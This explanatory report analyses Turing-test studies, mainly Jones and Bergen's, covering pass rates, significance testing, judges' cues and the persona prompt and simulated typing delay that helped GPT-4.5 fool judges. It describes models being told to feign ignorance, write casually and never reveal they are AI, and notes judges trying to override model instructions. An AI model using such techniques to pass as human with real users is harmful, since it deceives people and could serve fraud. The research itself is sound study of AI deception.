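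GPT-5's score is harder to compare with GPT-4.5's. The drop from 76% on Prolific to 59% could be due to the longer games, or GPT-5 may have been worse at playing this character. Testing GPT-5 in five-minute games would have helped to separate these explanations, but Jones and Bergen didn't do that.

In an August 2026 revision of their paper, Temtsin and colleagues accept that the models met the 50% standard at 15 minutes but stress that the margin had shrunk. They ask whether it would disappear in a longer game or one with no time limit. They also warn that under any fixed time limit, a chatbot can use up the judge's time with long replies, though the San Diego test's 300-character cap on messages makes this difficult. Their question about longer games is fair, and Jones and Bergen themselves propose games of an hour or more, which would be closer than a quick chat to a long-running scam.

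### Why did the earlier machines do so much worse?

Judges in New Zealand caught GPT-4-Turbo in 97% of games, but about a year later, judges in San Diego's experiments picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. Temtsin and colleagues think that short time limits may explain why machines passed in some experiments. Their own New Zealand data give this little support. The length of a game had no significant effect on whether the judge was right, and the few judges who decided about the machine within five minutes were all correct. However, judges made only one mistake in 37 games, so the data could hardly have shown an effect of length. The 15-minute experiment is better evidence against their view, because it gave judges slightly longer than the New Zealand judges took on average, and GPT-5 still won more than half of its games.

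The models had improved in the meantime, but this can't be the whole explanation either. In the San Diego researchers' two-party study, ordinary GPT-4 with a good persona prompt had passed in 54% of games. A three-party test is probably harder, but the format alone seems unlikely to reduce a machine's success rate from 54% to one in 37.

The prompts look like the most important difference. GPT-4-Turbo was told to write formally, while GPT-4.5 was told to play a casual character that the researchers had picked because it fooled judges. With a persona prompt, GPT-4o had passed in 77% of the students' two-party games. With a minimal prompt in the three-party test, it won only 21%, slightly less than ELIZA. Some of that gap must come from the change of format, but the 21% result shows that a capable model can do almost as badly in San Diego as GPT-4-Turbo did in New Zealand.

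The setting probably explains some of the remaining gap. The New Zealand judges came to a laboratory, practised beforehand and played a single game for as long as they liked. Many of the San Diego judges played eight rounds from home through a website that paid them. No one has tested GPT-4.5's persona under the New Zealand procedure, or the formal New Zealand prompt under the San Diego procedure, so how much each difference contributed is unknown.

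Much of the disagreement also arises because the studies tested different things. Jones and Bergen searched for a combination of model and prompt that would fool people, and showed that the one they found did. Temtsin and colleagues chose GPT-4-Turbo after asking several chatbots whether they were bots and whether they were men or women, and then holding a trial chat of ten questions. One prompt's failure is weak evidence about what the same model could do with a better prompt. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that their result may extend to other language models because progress since then has been gradual, but the San Diego results are strong evidence against that suggestion.

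### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all the language models in these experiments with more capable ones, and there are few controlled three-party results for the newer models. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish in only 36 games with no time limit, and 47% of the judges' final verdicts were correct. In *Who are you?*, a system imitated one of the study's authors to people who knew that author. It won 7 of 20 games against the real person, too few games to distinguish the result from chance.

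The existing results don't establish that a newer model would beat GPT-4.5's 73%. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, but it played longer games and used a prompt that the researchers had chosen by testing older models. Someone who wanted to know how well a current model can pass would have to repeat both the prompt search and the test.

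## What does a given pass rate mean?

Whether GPT-4 passed the Turing test in the 2024 Prolific study depends on the pass mark. Judges took it for a human in 54% of games, far above the 30% target that some writers take from Turing and slightly above the 50% that Jones and Bergen chose. But judges correctly identified real people as human in 67% of games, so GPT-4 was less convincing than a real person.

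### Choosing a pass mark

The 30% mark comes from Turing's forecast that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time. Its best-known use was in 2014, when the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and convinced 33% of its judges that it was human. Jones and Bergen call the 30% mark arbitrary and doubt that Turing meant it as a definition of success.

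The 30% mark is also very low. In the five-minute three-party test on Prolific, Jones and Bergen found that judges picked ELIZA over a real person in 20 of 73 games, or 27%. With so few games, ELIZA's true win rate could easily be 30% or more. A mark that a 1960s program may be able to reach is not much use for deciding whether people can still recognise a machine.

Jones and Bergen prefer a 50% threshold because judges no better than chance at identifying machines would produce that pass rate. This works well in a three-party test, where a machine indistinguishable from a person would win half the games, however trusting or suspicious the judge was.

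In a two-party test, a machine that chatted exactly like a person would pass as often as judges call real people human, so 50% has no such special meaning. If judges call people human 67% of the time, the machine would pass in 67% of games. If the judges were so suspicious that they called only 40% of people human, it would pass in 40% of games and fall short of a 50% pass mark.

Giunti relies on this distinction in his critique of Restrepo Echavarría's ten-game test, which appeared in *Minds and Machines* in 2026. He treats 50% as an absolute criterion that is valid only in the three-party test. The alternative is a relative criterion based on how close the machine's score comes to a human witness's. He also divides the 30% in Turing's forecast by the ideal 50% to get a "degree of humanness" of 0.6. For the two-party tests, dividing the machine's pass rate by the human pass rate gives 0.81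 for GPT-4 on Prolific, 0.33 for ELIZA and 1.08 for GPT-4o with undergraduates.

Giunti also separates the criterion, which is a probability, from the data, which only provide an estimate of it. If ChatGPT-4 had exactly met Turing's 30% target, about 15% of such experiments would still have had judges who were right at least nine times out of ten, as Restrepo Echavarría's were. So the result is decent evidence that ChatGPT-4's pass rate was below 50%, but weak evidence that it was below 30%. Restrepo Echavarría does not appear to have published a reply.

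Giunti's relative criterion is better for two-party tests because it accounts for how readily judges call anyone human. The table shows how much the result depends on the criterion.

| Machine and test | Machine's pass rate | People's pass rate | At least 30%? | Not significantly below 50%? | Level with people? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All bots, *Human or Not?* | 40% | 73% | yes | no | no |
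| Best GPT-4 witness, public test | 49.7% | 66% | yes | yes | no |
| GPT-4, Prolific | 54% | 67% | yes | yes | probably not |
| GPT-4o, undergraduates | 77% | 71% | yes | yes | yes |

The "probably not" is there because the 2024 paper appears to contain a mistake. Jones and Bergen report that people passed significantly more often than GPT-4, with a p-value of 0.017. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.) But the published pass rates correspond to 68 of 101 games for people and 54 of 100 for GPT-4, and the same kind of test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.054. Comparing people with GPT-3.5 gives exactly the published test statistic, 2.417, so the researchers seem to have reported the wrong comparison. The abstract of the final version uses the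 word "significantly" for GPT-4's lead over ELIZA but not for people's lead over GPT-4.

Still, people were probably more convincing than GPT-4. The public test had many more games, and even in judges' first games, Jones and Bergen found a pass rate of 63% for people and 51% for the best GPT-4 witness. A gap that large would very rarely arise by chance.

### How precise are the scores?

A win rate from a limited number of games is an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval gives the range of true win rates reasonably compatible with the result. The usual formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed win rate and n is the number of games. The intervals below were calculated for this report from the counts that Jones and Bergen published.

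GPT-4.5 won 185 of its 254 five-minute games, a pass rate of 72.8%. The standard error is 2.8 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The 95% confidence interval is about 67% to 78%, well above 50%.

GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%) in the 15-minute experiment, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 67%, so it may have been barely more convincing than people or much more convincing. LLaMa won 49 of 108 games (45%) against students, with an interval of about 36% to 55%.

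The formula treats every game as independent, but each player served as a human witness in several games. One unconvincing person could lose several of them, so the real uncertainty is probably a little larger.

The intervals also account only for chance, not for differences in who took part. LLaMa's win rate was 65% with Prolific participants and 45% with students. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 500. With a larger share of students in the sample, LLaMa's overall win rate would have been lower.

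### Why doesn't a score near 50% prove equality?

When a win rate is "not significantly different from chance", the data don't rule out 50%. That can happen because judges can't tell the machine from a person, or because the experiment had too few games to show that they can. A researcher who counts a non-significant result as a pass is treating the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no difference, as confirmed, and a small experiment makes such a result easy to get. Jones and Bergen acknowledge this problem, which Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford had raised in 1995.

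Suppose a machine's true win rate against students was 45%, so they could spot it slightly more often than not. It would still pass by Jones and Bergen's criterion in more than half of 108-game experiments.

GPT-4.5 with a minimal prompt won 32 of 76 games on Prolific, or 42%, which was not significantly below chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 53%, so this is little evidence that judges couldn't tell it from a person. Jones and Bergen don't count it as a robust pass, because the same witness clearly failed with the students, winning only 28% of its games.

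To show that a machine is about as convincing as a person, researchers would first have to decide how large a difference to ignore. They might accept any true win rate between 45% and 55%, for example, and then check whether the whole confidence interval falls inside that range. Even a machine that won exactly half its games would have to play nearly 400 for its 95% interval to fit. No machine in the San Diego three-party tests played more than 254 games under one time limit.

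Jones and Bergen use ELIZA as a manipulation check. They count a language model as passing only if ELIZA scores significantly below 50%, which would be unlikely if all the judges were guessing. ELIZA scored 22% in the 2024 study and 23% in the five-minute three-party test, so the judges must have learned something from the conversations.

But ELIZA is an easy case, because its score was 27 or 28 percentage points below 50%. An experiment that can detect a shortfall that large may still miss one of five points. A better check would add a witness whose true score was only slightly below 50%, although the researchers would need many more games to detect the difference.

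They also made the criterion somewhat stricter to adjust for the number of tests they ran, because researchers who run many tests will sometimes get a significant result by luck. *Etymologia* (2015) gives the example of five comparisons with a significance threshold of 0.05, where the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 25%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. In this example the threshold becomes 0.01, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less.

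A Bonferroni correction would help the machine in a Turing test, because the machine passes if researchers find no significant shortfall, and a stricter threshold makes a shortfall harder to find. A reverse Bonferroni correction loosens the threshold, but *Reversing Bonferroni* (2021) proposed it for a different situation, in which a conclusion depends on several significant results at once. With two independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, both would give a false alarm only 0.25% of the time, but researchers would also be more likely to miss a real effect. The paper recommends the method only for preregistered analyses, since researchers could otherwise loosen the threshold after seeing their data.

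In the San Diego tests of the two models with persona prompts, the correction halves the p-values for a shortfall, which has the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.10. For LLaMa against students, the correction lowers the p-value from about 0.17 to 0.08, so LLaMa still passes. But if the human had won two of the games that LLaMa won, the corrected value would have dropped below 0.05 and LLaMa would have failed.

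Jones and Bergen halved the p-values for the persona models but not for the models with minimal prompts. GPT-4.5 with a minimal prompt had a p-value of 0.09 on Prolific. Halving that gives about 0.04, so it would have failed there too.

A score significantly above 50% doesn't require confirming a null hypothesis, because the researchers have found a difference rather than failed to find one. Jones and Bergen tested for this separately, and GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt scored significantly above 50% in both groups. For GPT-5 they applied a correction in the usual direction, which makes significance harder to reach. It doubled the p-value from 0.023 to about 0.05, so they describe GPT-5's lead over people as only marginally significant.

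### Telling machines apart and being suspicious

A two-party pass rate depends both on how well judges can tell machines from people and on how readily they call anyone human. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two.

The theory assumes that each witness gives the judge a stronger or weaker impression of being human, and that the judge answers "human" if the impression is above some threshold. The threshold determines the judge's response bias, or tendency to favour one answer. A judge with a lower threshold calls more witnesses human. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average impressions that two kinds of witness leave, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, judges can't tell the two kinds apart.

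The 2024 pass rates give an estimate of d′ if impressions follow a bell curve with the same spread for every kind of witness. People passed in 67% of games, so the average impression they made was 0.44 standard deviations above the threshold. GPT-4 passed in 54%, which puts its average 0.10 above the threshold, so d′ between people and GPT-4 is about 0.34. ELIZA passed in 22%, which puts its average 0.77 below the threshold, so d′ between people and ELIZA is about 1.21. Jones and Bergen did not publish these estimates or the conversions that follow.

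Judges called GPT-4 human about half the time, but they called people human more often, so they don't seem to have been at chance overall. The d′ estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.7. But judges' first games in the public test give a similar d′ of 0.31, with an interval from about 0.14 to 0.48, so the judges probably had some ability to tell GPT-4 from a person.

The calculation also shows how much a pass rate can change when judges get no better at telling machines from people. Suppose the Prolific judges had known that three out of four of them were talking to a machine, and had raised their threshold by half a standard deviation. People's pass rate would have dropped to 48% and GPT-4's to 34%. GPT-4 would have fallen short of the 50% pass mark, even though d′ would still have been 0.34. Dividing GPT-4's pass rate by people's doesn't entirely remove the bias, because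 that ratio would have dropped from 0.81 to 0.72.

In a three-party test, the judge can pick the witness who left the more human impression, so the threshold no longer matters. If the two impressions are independent, the standard deviation of the difference between them is √2 times that of a single impression. The judge should then be right in Φ(d′/√2) of games, where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Judges should therefore identify the human in about 60% of games against GPT-4 and 80% against ELIZA.

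The prediction for ELIZA is close to the actual results. Judges were right in 102 of 133 games against ELIZA (77%) in the five-minute three-party test, and in 83% in the 15-minute test. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the conversion assumes that judges are equally sensitive in both formats. A judge with two conversations has less time for each, and the three-party tests also had different judges and human witnesses.

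Nobody has run the corresponding San Diego test for GPT-4. But if the 60% prediction is even roughly right, the change of format explains little of GPT-4-Turbo's poor result in New Zealand.

The same assumptions give a rough idea of how much it helps a judge to compare the machine with a real person. In a two-party test with equal numbers of people and machines, an unbiased judge would be correct about 57% of the time with GPT-4 and 73% with ELIZA. Direct comparison would raise these figures to 60% and 80%, so it should help less when the machine is hard to spot.

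### How can a machine seem more human than a person?

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its three-party games, where 50% would mean that judges could not tell it from people. Judges therefore did respond to a difference, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it. Their accuracy of 27% corresponds to a d′ of about −0.86, which is negative because the machine seemed more human than the people did. The gap is more than twice as large as the one between people and GPT-4 in 2024, and in the opposite direction. A judge who had known this could have been right 73% of the time by picking the witness who seemed less human.

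One could therefore say that GPT-4.5 failed, since Turing's test is supposed to show whether a machine is indistinguishable from a person, and GPT-4.5 was distinguishable. Jones and Bergen raise this objection but don't accept it, because people also differ in how human they seem to strangers. If two people competed as witnesses, one might win most of the games because of their personality or writing style. On this view, GPT-4.5 fitted judges' expectations of a person better than most people do, just as a machine could write better poetry or code than most people.

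The size of the gap is compatible with this. A d′ of −0.86 means that GPT-4.5's average impression was more human than about 80% of the impressions people left. If those impressions differed only because some people are more convincing than others, about one person in five would be more convincing than GPT-4.5. But some of the variation must come from the judges and from chance, so the true share is probably smaller.

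The win rate alone doesn't show how many people GPT-4.5 can outperform. It might beat nearly every human witness about 73% of the time, or beat most of them almost always and lose regularly to a convincing minority. To find out, researchers would need many more games from each human witness than the four each person was due to play in the five-minute experiment. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play a slangy, introverted 19-year-old. That would be a fairer comparison, because the researchers gave only GPT-4.5 a character, which they had chosen for its success, but nobody appears to have tried it.

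A win rate of 73% suggests that the model doesn't behave like a human participant, which is a problem for researchers who want to use it in experiments in place of people. As a measure of deception, though, 73% is a stronger result than 50%, because a fraudster needs the victim to believe the fake person is real, whether or not that person seems typical.

A win rate above 50% may also be less durable than one of 50%. If a machine were indistinguishable from people, its win rate would stay at 50% however much practice judges had, because there would be no difference for them to learn. GPT-4.5's 73% depends on judges continuing to misread a real difference. The San Diego judges got no feedback on their verdicts, so they had little chance to correct themselves. If they had discovered that the more human-seeming witness was usually the machine, GPT-4.5's win rate could have dropped well below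 50% without any change in the model.

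## What did judges look for, and what gave the machines away?

In all three of their main experiments, Jones and Bergen categorized the questions judges asked and the reasons judges gave for their verdicts.

### What judges asked

In the three-party study, judges made small talk in 61% of games, for example by asking what the witness did for a living. In 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked outright whether the witness was human, and in 13% they tested whether the witness was aware of things like the weather or the game's screen. Only 12% of games included the questions about knowledge and reasoning that Turing had imagined.

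| Study | Most common questions | Questions that went with correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public test, 2023 | small talk 27%, knowledge and reasoning 23%, awareness of the situation 17% | other languages, humour, human experience |
| Prolific study, 2024 | small talk 36%, social and emotional 25%, knowledge and reasoning 13% | accusing the witness of being an AI, logic and maths, human experience |
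| Three-party study, 2025 | small talk 61%, social and emotional 50%, asking outright 19% | odd remarks, attempts to override the model's instructions |

Small talk was the most common category in every study, and questions about knowledge became less common after the public test. The rise in small talk from 36% to 61% is harder to interpret. One game can fall into several categories, and the five figures for the three-party study add up to 155%, while the three for 2024 add up to 74%. Judges with two witnesses may have asked a wider range of questions. People sorted the games in the earlier studies, but GPT-4o sorted them in the three-party study (Jones and Bergen, 2025, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, preprint), and it may have applied the labels more freely.

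Two people who labelled the same 100 games from the 2024 study agreed on about two-thirds of the labels for questions and only half of the labels for reasons, so small differences between categories mean little.

### Which questions went with correct verdicts?

Judges in the public test were most often right when they switched to a language other than English, tested the witness's humour or asked about human experiences. They were least often right when they asked about opinions, daily activities or the weather. Some reasoned that a random stranger was unlikely to share their unusual background, so a witness who did was probably a machine.

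In the 2024 study, judges were right in about 60% of all games. They were right 80% of the time when they accused the witness of being an AI, 78% when they asked about logic or maths, and 75% when they asked about human experiences.

In the three-party study, judges were most accurate when they said something strange, such as a string of random letters, or tried to make the model ignore its instructions. Few judges tried either. Questions about the weather again worked poorly, perhaps because the prompts told the models to make an educated guess.

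Questions about human experience had gone from among the best ways to spot a machine to among the worst. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from a great deal of writing about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. That was already true of GPT-4, so it can't explain the change by itself. Newer models may use such material better. The format may also matter, since a judge in a three-party test can compare the machine's answer with a real person's hurried one.

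Jones and Bergen stress that these are all correlations, so a question can be associated with correct verdicts without causing them. Accusations are the clearest example, because a judge who accuses the witness is usually already suspicious. Judges who try unusual questions may also be better at the game in general.

Most witnesses in the two-party tests were machines, so a judge who always answered "machine" would have been right in 75% of games in the 2024 study and 83% in the public test. A question that only made judges more suspicious would therefore look effective, even if it didn't help them tell machines from people. In the 2024 study, judges who asked the best questions were right about as often as they would have been by always answering "machine".

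Suspecting everyone doesn't help a judge in a three-party test, which makes the result for odd remarks somewhat more convincing. But those games mixed strong machines with weak ones. Some judges may have started typing nonsense because ELIZA's replies already made no sense, and they would probably have identified it as a machine anyway. To find out whether a question works, researchers would have to tell randomly chosen judges to use it and compare their accuracy with that of other judges. Jones and Bergen propose such an experiment, but none of these three studies included one.

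### The reasons judges gave

Judges cited the witness's style of writing more than anything else. It accounted for 35% of reasons in 2023, 43% in 2024 and 27% in the three-party study. In that last study, the flow of the exchange came second at 23%. Flow includes things like dodging questions and whether the conversation ran smoothly. Style's share may have dropped partly because the 2024 study counted a smooth conversation as style, while the three-party study counted it as flow.

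Many judges could only report a gut feeling. One was 87% confident that GPT-4.5 was the human because it "had human vibes", while the real person had "human imitation vibes".

Judges also disagreed about what human writing looks like. In Jones and Bergen's public test, judges called witnesses machines for being too formal or too informal, too wordy or too brief, and for grammar that was too good or unconvincingly bad. This disagreement predates ChatGPT. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a self-description, such as a dating profile. Some took grammatical errors as a sign of a poor AI, and others as a sign of a fallible human. Participants' accuracy stayed close to chance even when they could earn money for correct answers.

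Informality was a particularly unreliable sign of a person in the public test. Judges often mentioned slang and abbreviations when they mistook a machine for a person, but rarely when they correctly recognised a person. The reverse was true of a plausible backstory. The researchers had told the most successful models to write casually, so the casual tone that misled judges came from the prompt.

In the three-party study, the reasons that accompanied the most correct verdicts were how directly the witness handled questions and the witness's lack of knowledge. One judge chose a witness as the human for not knowing "something that any AI should know". A language model is trained on far more text than any person reads, so to pass as human it has to feign the ignorance that most people really have of most subjects. Decades ago, a witness who couldn't answer would have looked like a limited computer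 program.

It isn't clear how well either reason works against a good imitation. The accuracy figures combine games against all six machines, including models whose minimal prompt didn't tell them to play down their knowledge. One complaint about how witnesses handled questions was that a witness always answered with another question. ELIZA's therapist script often does that, so some of the accuracy may come from games against ELIZA.

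*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) found that live judges, people reading transcripts and AI models acting as judges all gave very similar reasons for their verdicts.

### Why did judges take ELIZA for a person?

Some of the judges who picked ELIZA as the human in the three-party study were probably careless. Others reasoned that ELIZA didn't behave like an AI. They found it sarcastic, or thought an AI would never be so rude. One judge noticed that only one witness was trying to help and concluded that the other must be the person, reasoning that AI doesn't know how to be unhelpful. Another was completely certain that ELIZA was a typical confused human with nothing to talk about.

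Rudeness could also count against a witness. In one game, a judge was 87% confident that ELIZA was the human and explained that a real human would hopefully not be "this hostile", apparently referring to the actual human.

Similar reasoning had appeared in the public test, where some judges thought ELIZA was too bad to be a current AI. They chose it as the human because it seemed to understand so little, although people in the 1960s had credited it with understanding. ELIZA also lacked the wordiness and eagerness to please that people associate with chatbots, and it was so noncommittal that it rarely said anything false.

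Judges who talked for longer in the five-minute games were less often right about ELIZA, probably because of which judges kept talking rather than because ELIZA became more convincing. Judges could end a game early, and those who recognised ELIZA at once had little reason to continue, so the long games would mostly be the ones in which the judge was unsure.

ELIZA's score is therefore an imperfect measure of how attentive judges were. A judge could read every message carefully and still choose ELIZA because of a wrong idea about how machines behave.

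### Cues that judges missed

Judges can fail because a machine's messages are indistinguishable from a person's, or because the messages contain clues that the judge doesn't use. To test this, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave detection software both conversations from each of 557 games in the five-minute three-party study. The human judges had been right in 55% of these games. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right in 89% when given only the witnesses' messages.

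Detectors of this kind estimate how likely a language model would be to produce each word. Text made up of likely words probably came from a model, because people choose words less predictably. A program that looked only at how often the witnesses used each word did no better than guessing, so the cue wasn't simply that models used certain words more often.

GPTZero did about equally well whether or not the model had a persona prompt. Human judges were right in 69% of games without the prompt and 40% of games with it. So the persona hid or reversed the signs people relied on, but left a statistical pattern that people can't calculate in their heads. GPTZero was weak only against ELIZA, whose stock replies don't resemble a language model's, and got 59% of those games right. GPTZero is newer than the witnesses, though, and may have learned from examples of their writing.

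Judges also missed some much simpler cues. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed more than 3,800 people pairs of answers to questions about short stories. In each pair, a person had written one answer and a GPT model the other. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation could identify the source about 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5.

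GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges noticed. Length gave GPT-5 away much less. Its other giveaways were mostly punctuation and a lack of typing errors, which judges used only a little. Judges' sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5 when they had to pick the AI's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they had to pick the human's. GPT-5 was slightly harder to detect, but judges also made poorer use of the evidence that remained.

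The study also gives some reason to take judges' explanations seriously. The reasons people gave were closer to the features that predicted their choices than GPT-5's reasons were when it was the judge. But these judges were comparing finished answers, and someone in a fast conversation may be less aware of what influenced them. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) studied live teamwork by text and found that the features people treated as signs of a human were only weakly and inconsistently related to whether their teammate was human.

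### Who judged better?

In the public test, people who knew more about language models were more accurate. Most of the difference was between people who knew nothing and people who knew at least something. The more knowledgeable people may have just been more suspicious, since answering "machine" more often would have raised anyone's accuracy. When Jones and Bergen repeated the analysis using d′, which corrects for this bias, no personal characteristic had a significant effect.

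Later results fit this explanation, since neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use helped judges in the 2024 study or the three-party study. Other characteristics mattered in some groups but not in others. Older judges did worse in the 2024 study. Among the Prolific workers in the three-party study, women were less accurate than men, and people who rated AI as more intelligent were also less accurate. Neither difference appeared among the students. The studies tested so many characteristics that a few such differences could easily be due to chance.

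There is better evidence that practice helps. Players in the public test, who learned the witness's identity after each game, improved at recognising people as well as machines, so they weren't just becoming more suspicious. The Prolific workers in the three-party study also improved, even without feedback between games, although Rahimov and colleagues had described a decline. Nobody has yet run a controlled three-party test that trains judges with feedback to show how much they can learn.

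The largest difference was between the two groups in the three-party study, where students were right in 61% of their games and Prolific workers in 47%, against the same machines. Jones and Bergen suggest that students did better because they share common ground, such as campus life and slang.

The questions judges asked give only limited support to the idea that common ground helped the students. Students did better than Prolific workers with every type of question but one, and their advantage was largest for logic and maths and for current events, neither of which requires any knowledge of campus. Common ground could still have helped, since a student may recognise another student's tone whatever the topic. The students also may not have been better judges at all. Accuracy in a three-party test depends on the human witness too, and students may have been easier to recognise as human. Having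 students judge Prolific workers and Prolific workers judge students would separate these explanations.

### A test in Finnish

If common ground protects people from being deceived, it should be hard for a machine to pass as human in a small language community. Before collecting their data, Segersven and Henttonen predicted that Finnish judges would identify the machine more often than chance, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. They also had evidence from an earlier imitation game between people, in which even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it difficult to pass as majority Finns.

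The test ran in May 2026 with 36 people from a participant database at Tampere University. Each participant judged one game while serving as the human witness in another. The judge typed a question, and the answers from a person and from ChatGPT 5.2 appeared together. The judge then picked the one they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. After at least three questions, and five on average, the judge gave a final verdict on the whole conversation. Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

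The researchers had the model write its own role prompt, and the software prompted it to make each answer about as long as the human's. These judges therefore could not identify the model by the length of its answers, which had given GPT-4 away in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

The prediction failed. Of the 178 judgements made during play, 66 were correct (37%), 70 were wrong (39%) and 42 were undecided. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct (47%), 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen subtract the wrong verdicts from the correct ones and divide by the total, so perfect judging scores 1 and guessing scores 0. The final verdicts scored 0.03, with a 95% interval from about −0.30 to 0.36. The Finnish judges clearly weren't good at the task, but with 36 games they could have been moderately better or worse than chance.

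The researchers then sorted the 178 judgements by what the judge had relied on.

| What the judge relied on | Share of judgements | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes and feelings | 41% | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 33% | −0.35 |
| Known strengths and weaknesses of language models | 14% | 0.29 |
| Experience of the physical world | 8% | 0.00 |
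| Consistency with earlier answers | 5% | −0.11 |

Language was the second most common basis for a judgement and the least reliable. Half the judges started with it. Judges explicitly mentioned colloquial Finnish in 23 judgements and always took it as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their 10-year-old selves. One recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18, while the other gave more general advice in casual Finnish. The judge took the casual answer as the human's because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb form.

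Judges in the public test had made the same mistake with English slang three years earlier. In the sociologists' earlier games, where people imitated other people, language had been the most reliable cue because outsiders got the local way of talking slightly wrong. ChatGPT 5.2 could produce colloquial Finnish, and it was prompted to use everyday expressions and incomplete sentences.

The scores for the other categories are less reliable. The two researchers initially disagreed about 39% of the judgements and settled them by discussion. The positive score for knowledge of language models comes from only 24 judgements and narrowly misses statistical significance. The result for colloquial Finnish depends less on the coding, because the judges named that cue themselves.

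Judges' confidence was a poor guide to which approach worked. Judges who relied at least once on signs of a personal self were less sure of their final verdict than those who never did, even though that approach led to more correct judgements than wrong ones.

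## How much of the success came from the persona prompt?

In Jones and Bergen's five-minute three-party games, GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time with a persona prompt and 36% with a minimal prompt. LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56% with the persona prompt and 38% with the minimal one. Neither model could reliably compete with real people without the persona prompt.

### The character and the briefing

The character is a 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, is a bit nerdy and introverted, and doesn't try very hard to convince anyone. Jones and Bergen described this person and the character's typing style in about 140 words. They added a much longer briefing with the game's rules, recent news, the top three songs in the US charts, and a name, home city and local time for the character to use.

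Most of the instructions ask for behavior that judges don't expect from a machine. The expectations in the table come mainly from the reasons judges gave for deciding they were talking to an AI in the 2023 public test. Matching them to the instructions is an interpretation, because Jones and Bergen didn't explain each instruction separately.

| Instruction | Expectation it contradicts | Which prompt? |
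| --- | --- | --- |
| Usually write fewer than five words | AI is wordy | persona |
| No full stop at the end, no apostrophes for missing letters | AI's grammar is too good | persona |
| Some slang, but not in every other word | AI is formal, or its slang sounds forced | persona |
| Limited knowledge, and no pretending otherwise | AI knows too much | persona |
| Speak only American English | AI can answer in any language | persona |
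| Stay relaxed and don't try hard to convince | AI tries too hard to seem human | persona |
| Be dry and sometimes a bit funny | AI is polite, helpful and bland | persona |
| Ask questions back, but not every time | A chatbot always answers with a question | persona |
| Recent news and popular songs | AI doesn't know current events | both |
| A name, a city and the local time | AI has no home and gets time zones wrong | both |
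| The rules and a description of the screen | AI doesn't know what game it is playing | both |
| Make an educated guess about the weather | AI can't look out of the window | both |

The minimal prompt had no character but included the same briefing, with instructions to keep most messages under 30 characters, avoid special symbols and never suggest that the model was an AI. Comparing the two prompts therefore shows how much the character and its typing style added for a model that already had this briefing.

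Several of the instructions also limited how strongly the model played its persona. In the 2024 Prolific study, Jones and Bergen found that judges often called a witness an AI because it seemed to be forcing a persona or was too informal, and they made the same complaints about real people. The prompt for Dragon, the best GPT-4 witness in the public test, had already banned "mate" and "innit" as dated slang. Judges in that test had mentioned overuse of "mate" as a sign of a forced persona.

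### A delay that imitates typing

The software held back each of the machine's replies for a number of seconds given by this formula:

delay = 1 + N(0.3, 0.03) × characters in the reply + N(0.03, 0.003) × characters in the previous message + Γ(2.5, 0.25)

N(0.3, 0.03) represents the time needed to type one character, drawn at random from a bell curve with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.03. This works out at about 40 words a minute. The much smaller number after it represents the time needed to read one character of the judge's message. Γ(2.5, 0.25) is a random number from a gamma distribution, which is usually small but occasionally much larger, like a pause for thought. It averages about 0.6 seconds if 0.25 is the distribution's scale, as in Python's standard functions.

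Suppose the judge sends 40 characters and the model answers with 20. The average delay is 1 + 6 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 8.8 seconds, and the random parts will usually keep it between 8 and 10.

A reply of the maximum 300 characters would take more than 90 seconds, nearly a third of a five-minute game. A wordy model therefore seemed slow and had fewer chances to talk. The delay worked the same way with both prompts, so it can't by itself explain the difference between them. But if the models wrote longer replies without the persona, the delay would have added to their disadvantage.

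The imitation of typing seems to have been convincing. In the public test, Jones and Bergen found that judges who decided they were talking to a human gave slow replies as a reason about equally often for people and machines. In the Prolific study, one judge was completely certain that GPT-4 was human because it had taken a while to Google Addis Ababa.

### How the researchers found a good prompt

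In 2023, Jones and Bergen released their 45 model witnesses in batches and revised the prompts after reading transcripts and verdicts. Their software also favoured witnesses with a good record. It counted each witness's wins and losses, weighted by the judges' confidence. Before each game, it drew a random pass rate for every witness from a beta distribution, which covered the rates that were plausible given the witness's record. The witness with the highest draw played. Past winners usually drew high numbers, but a witness with few games sometimes did too, because its record left a wide range of rates plausible.

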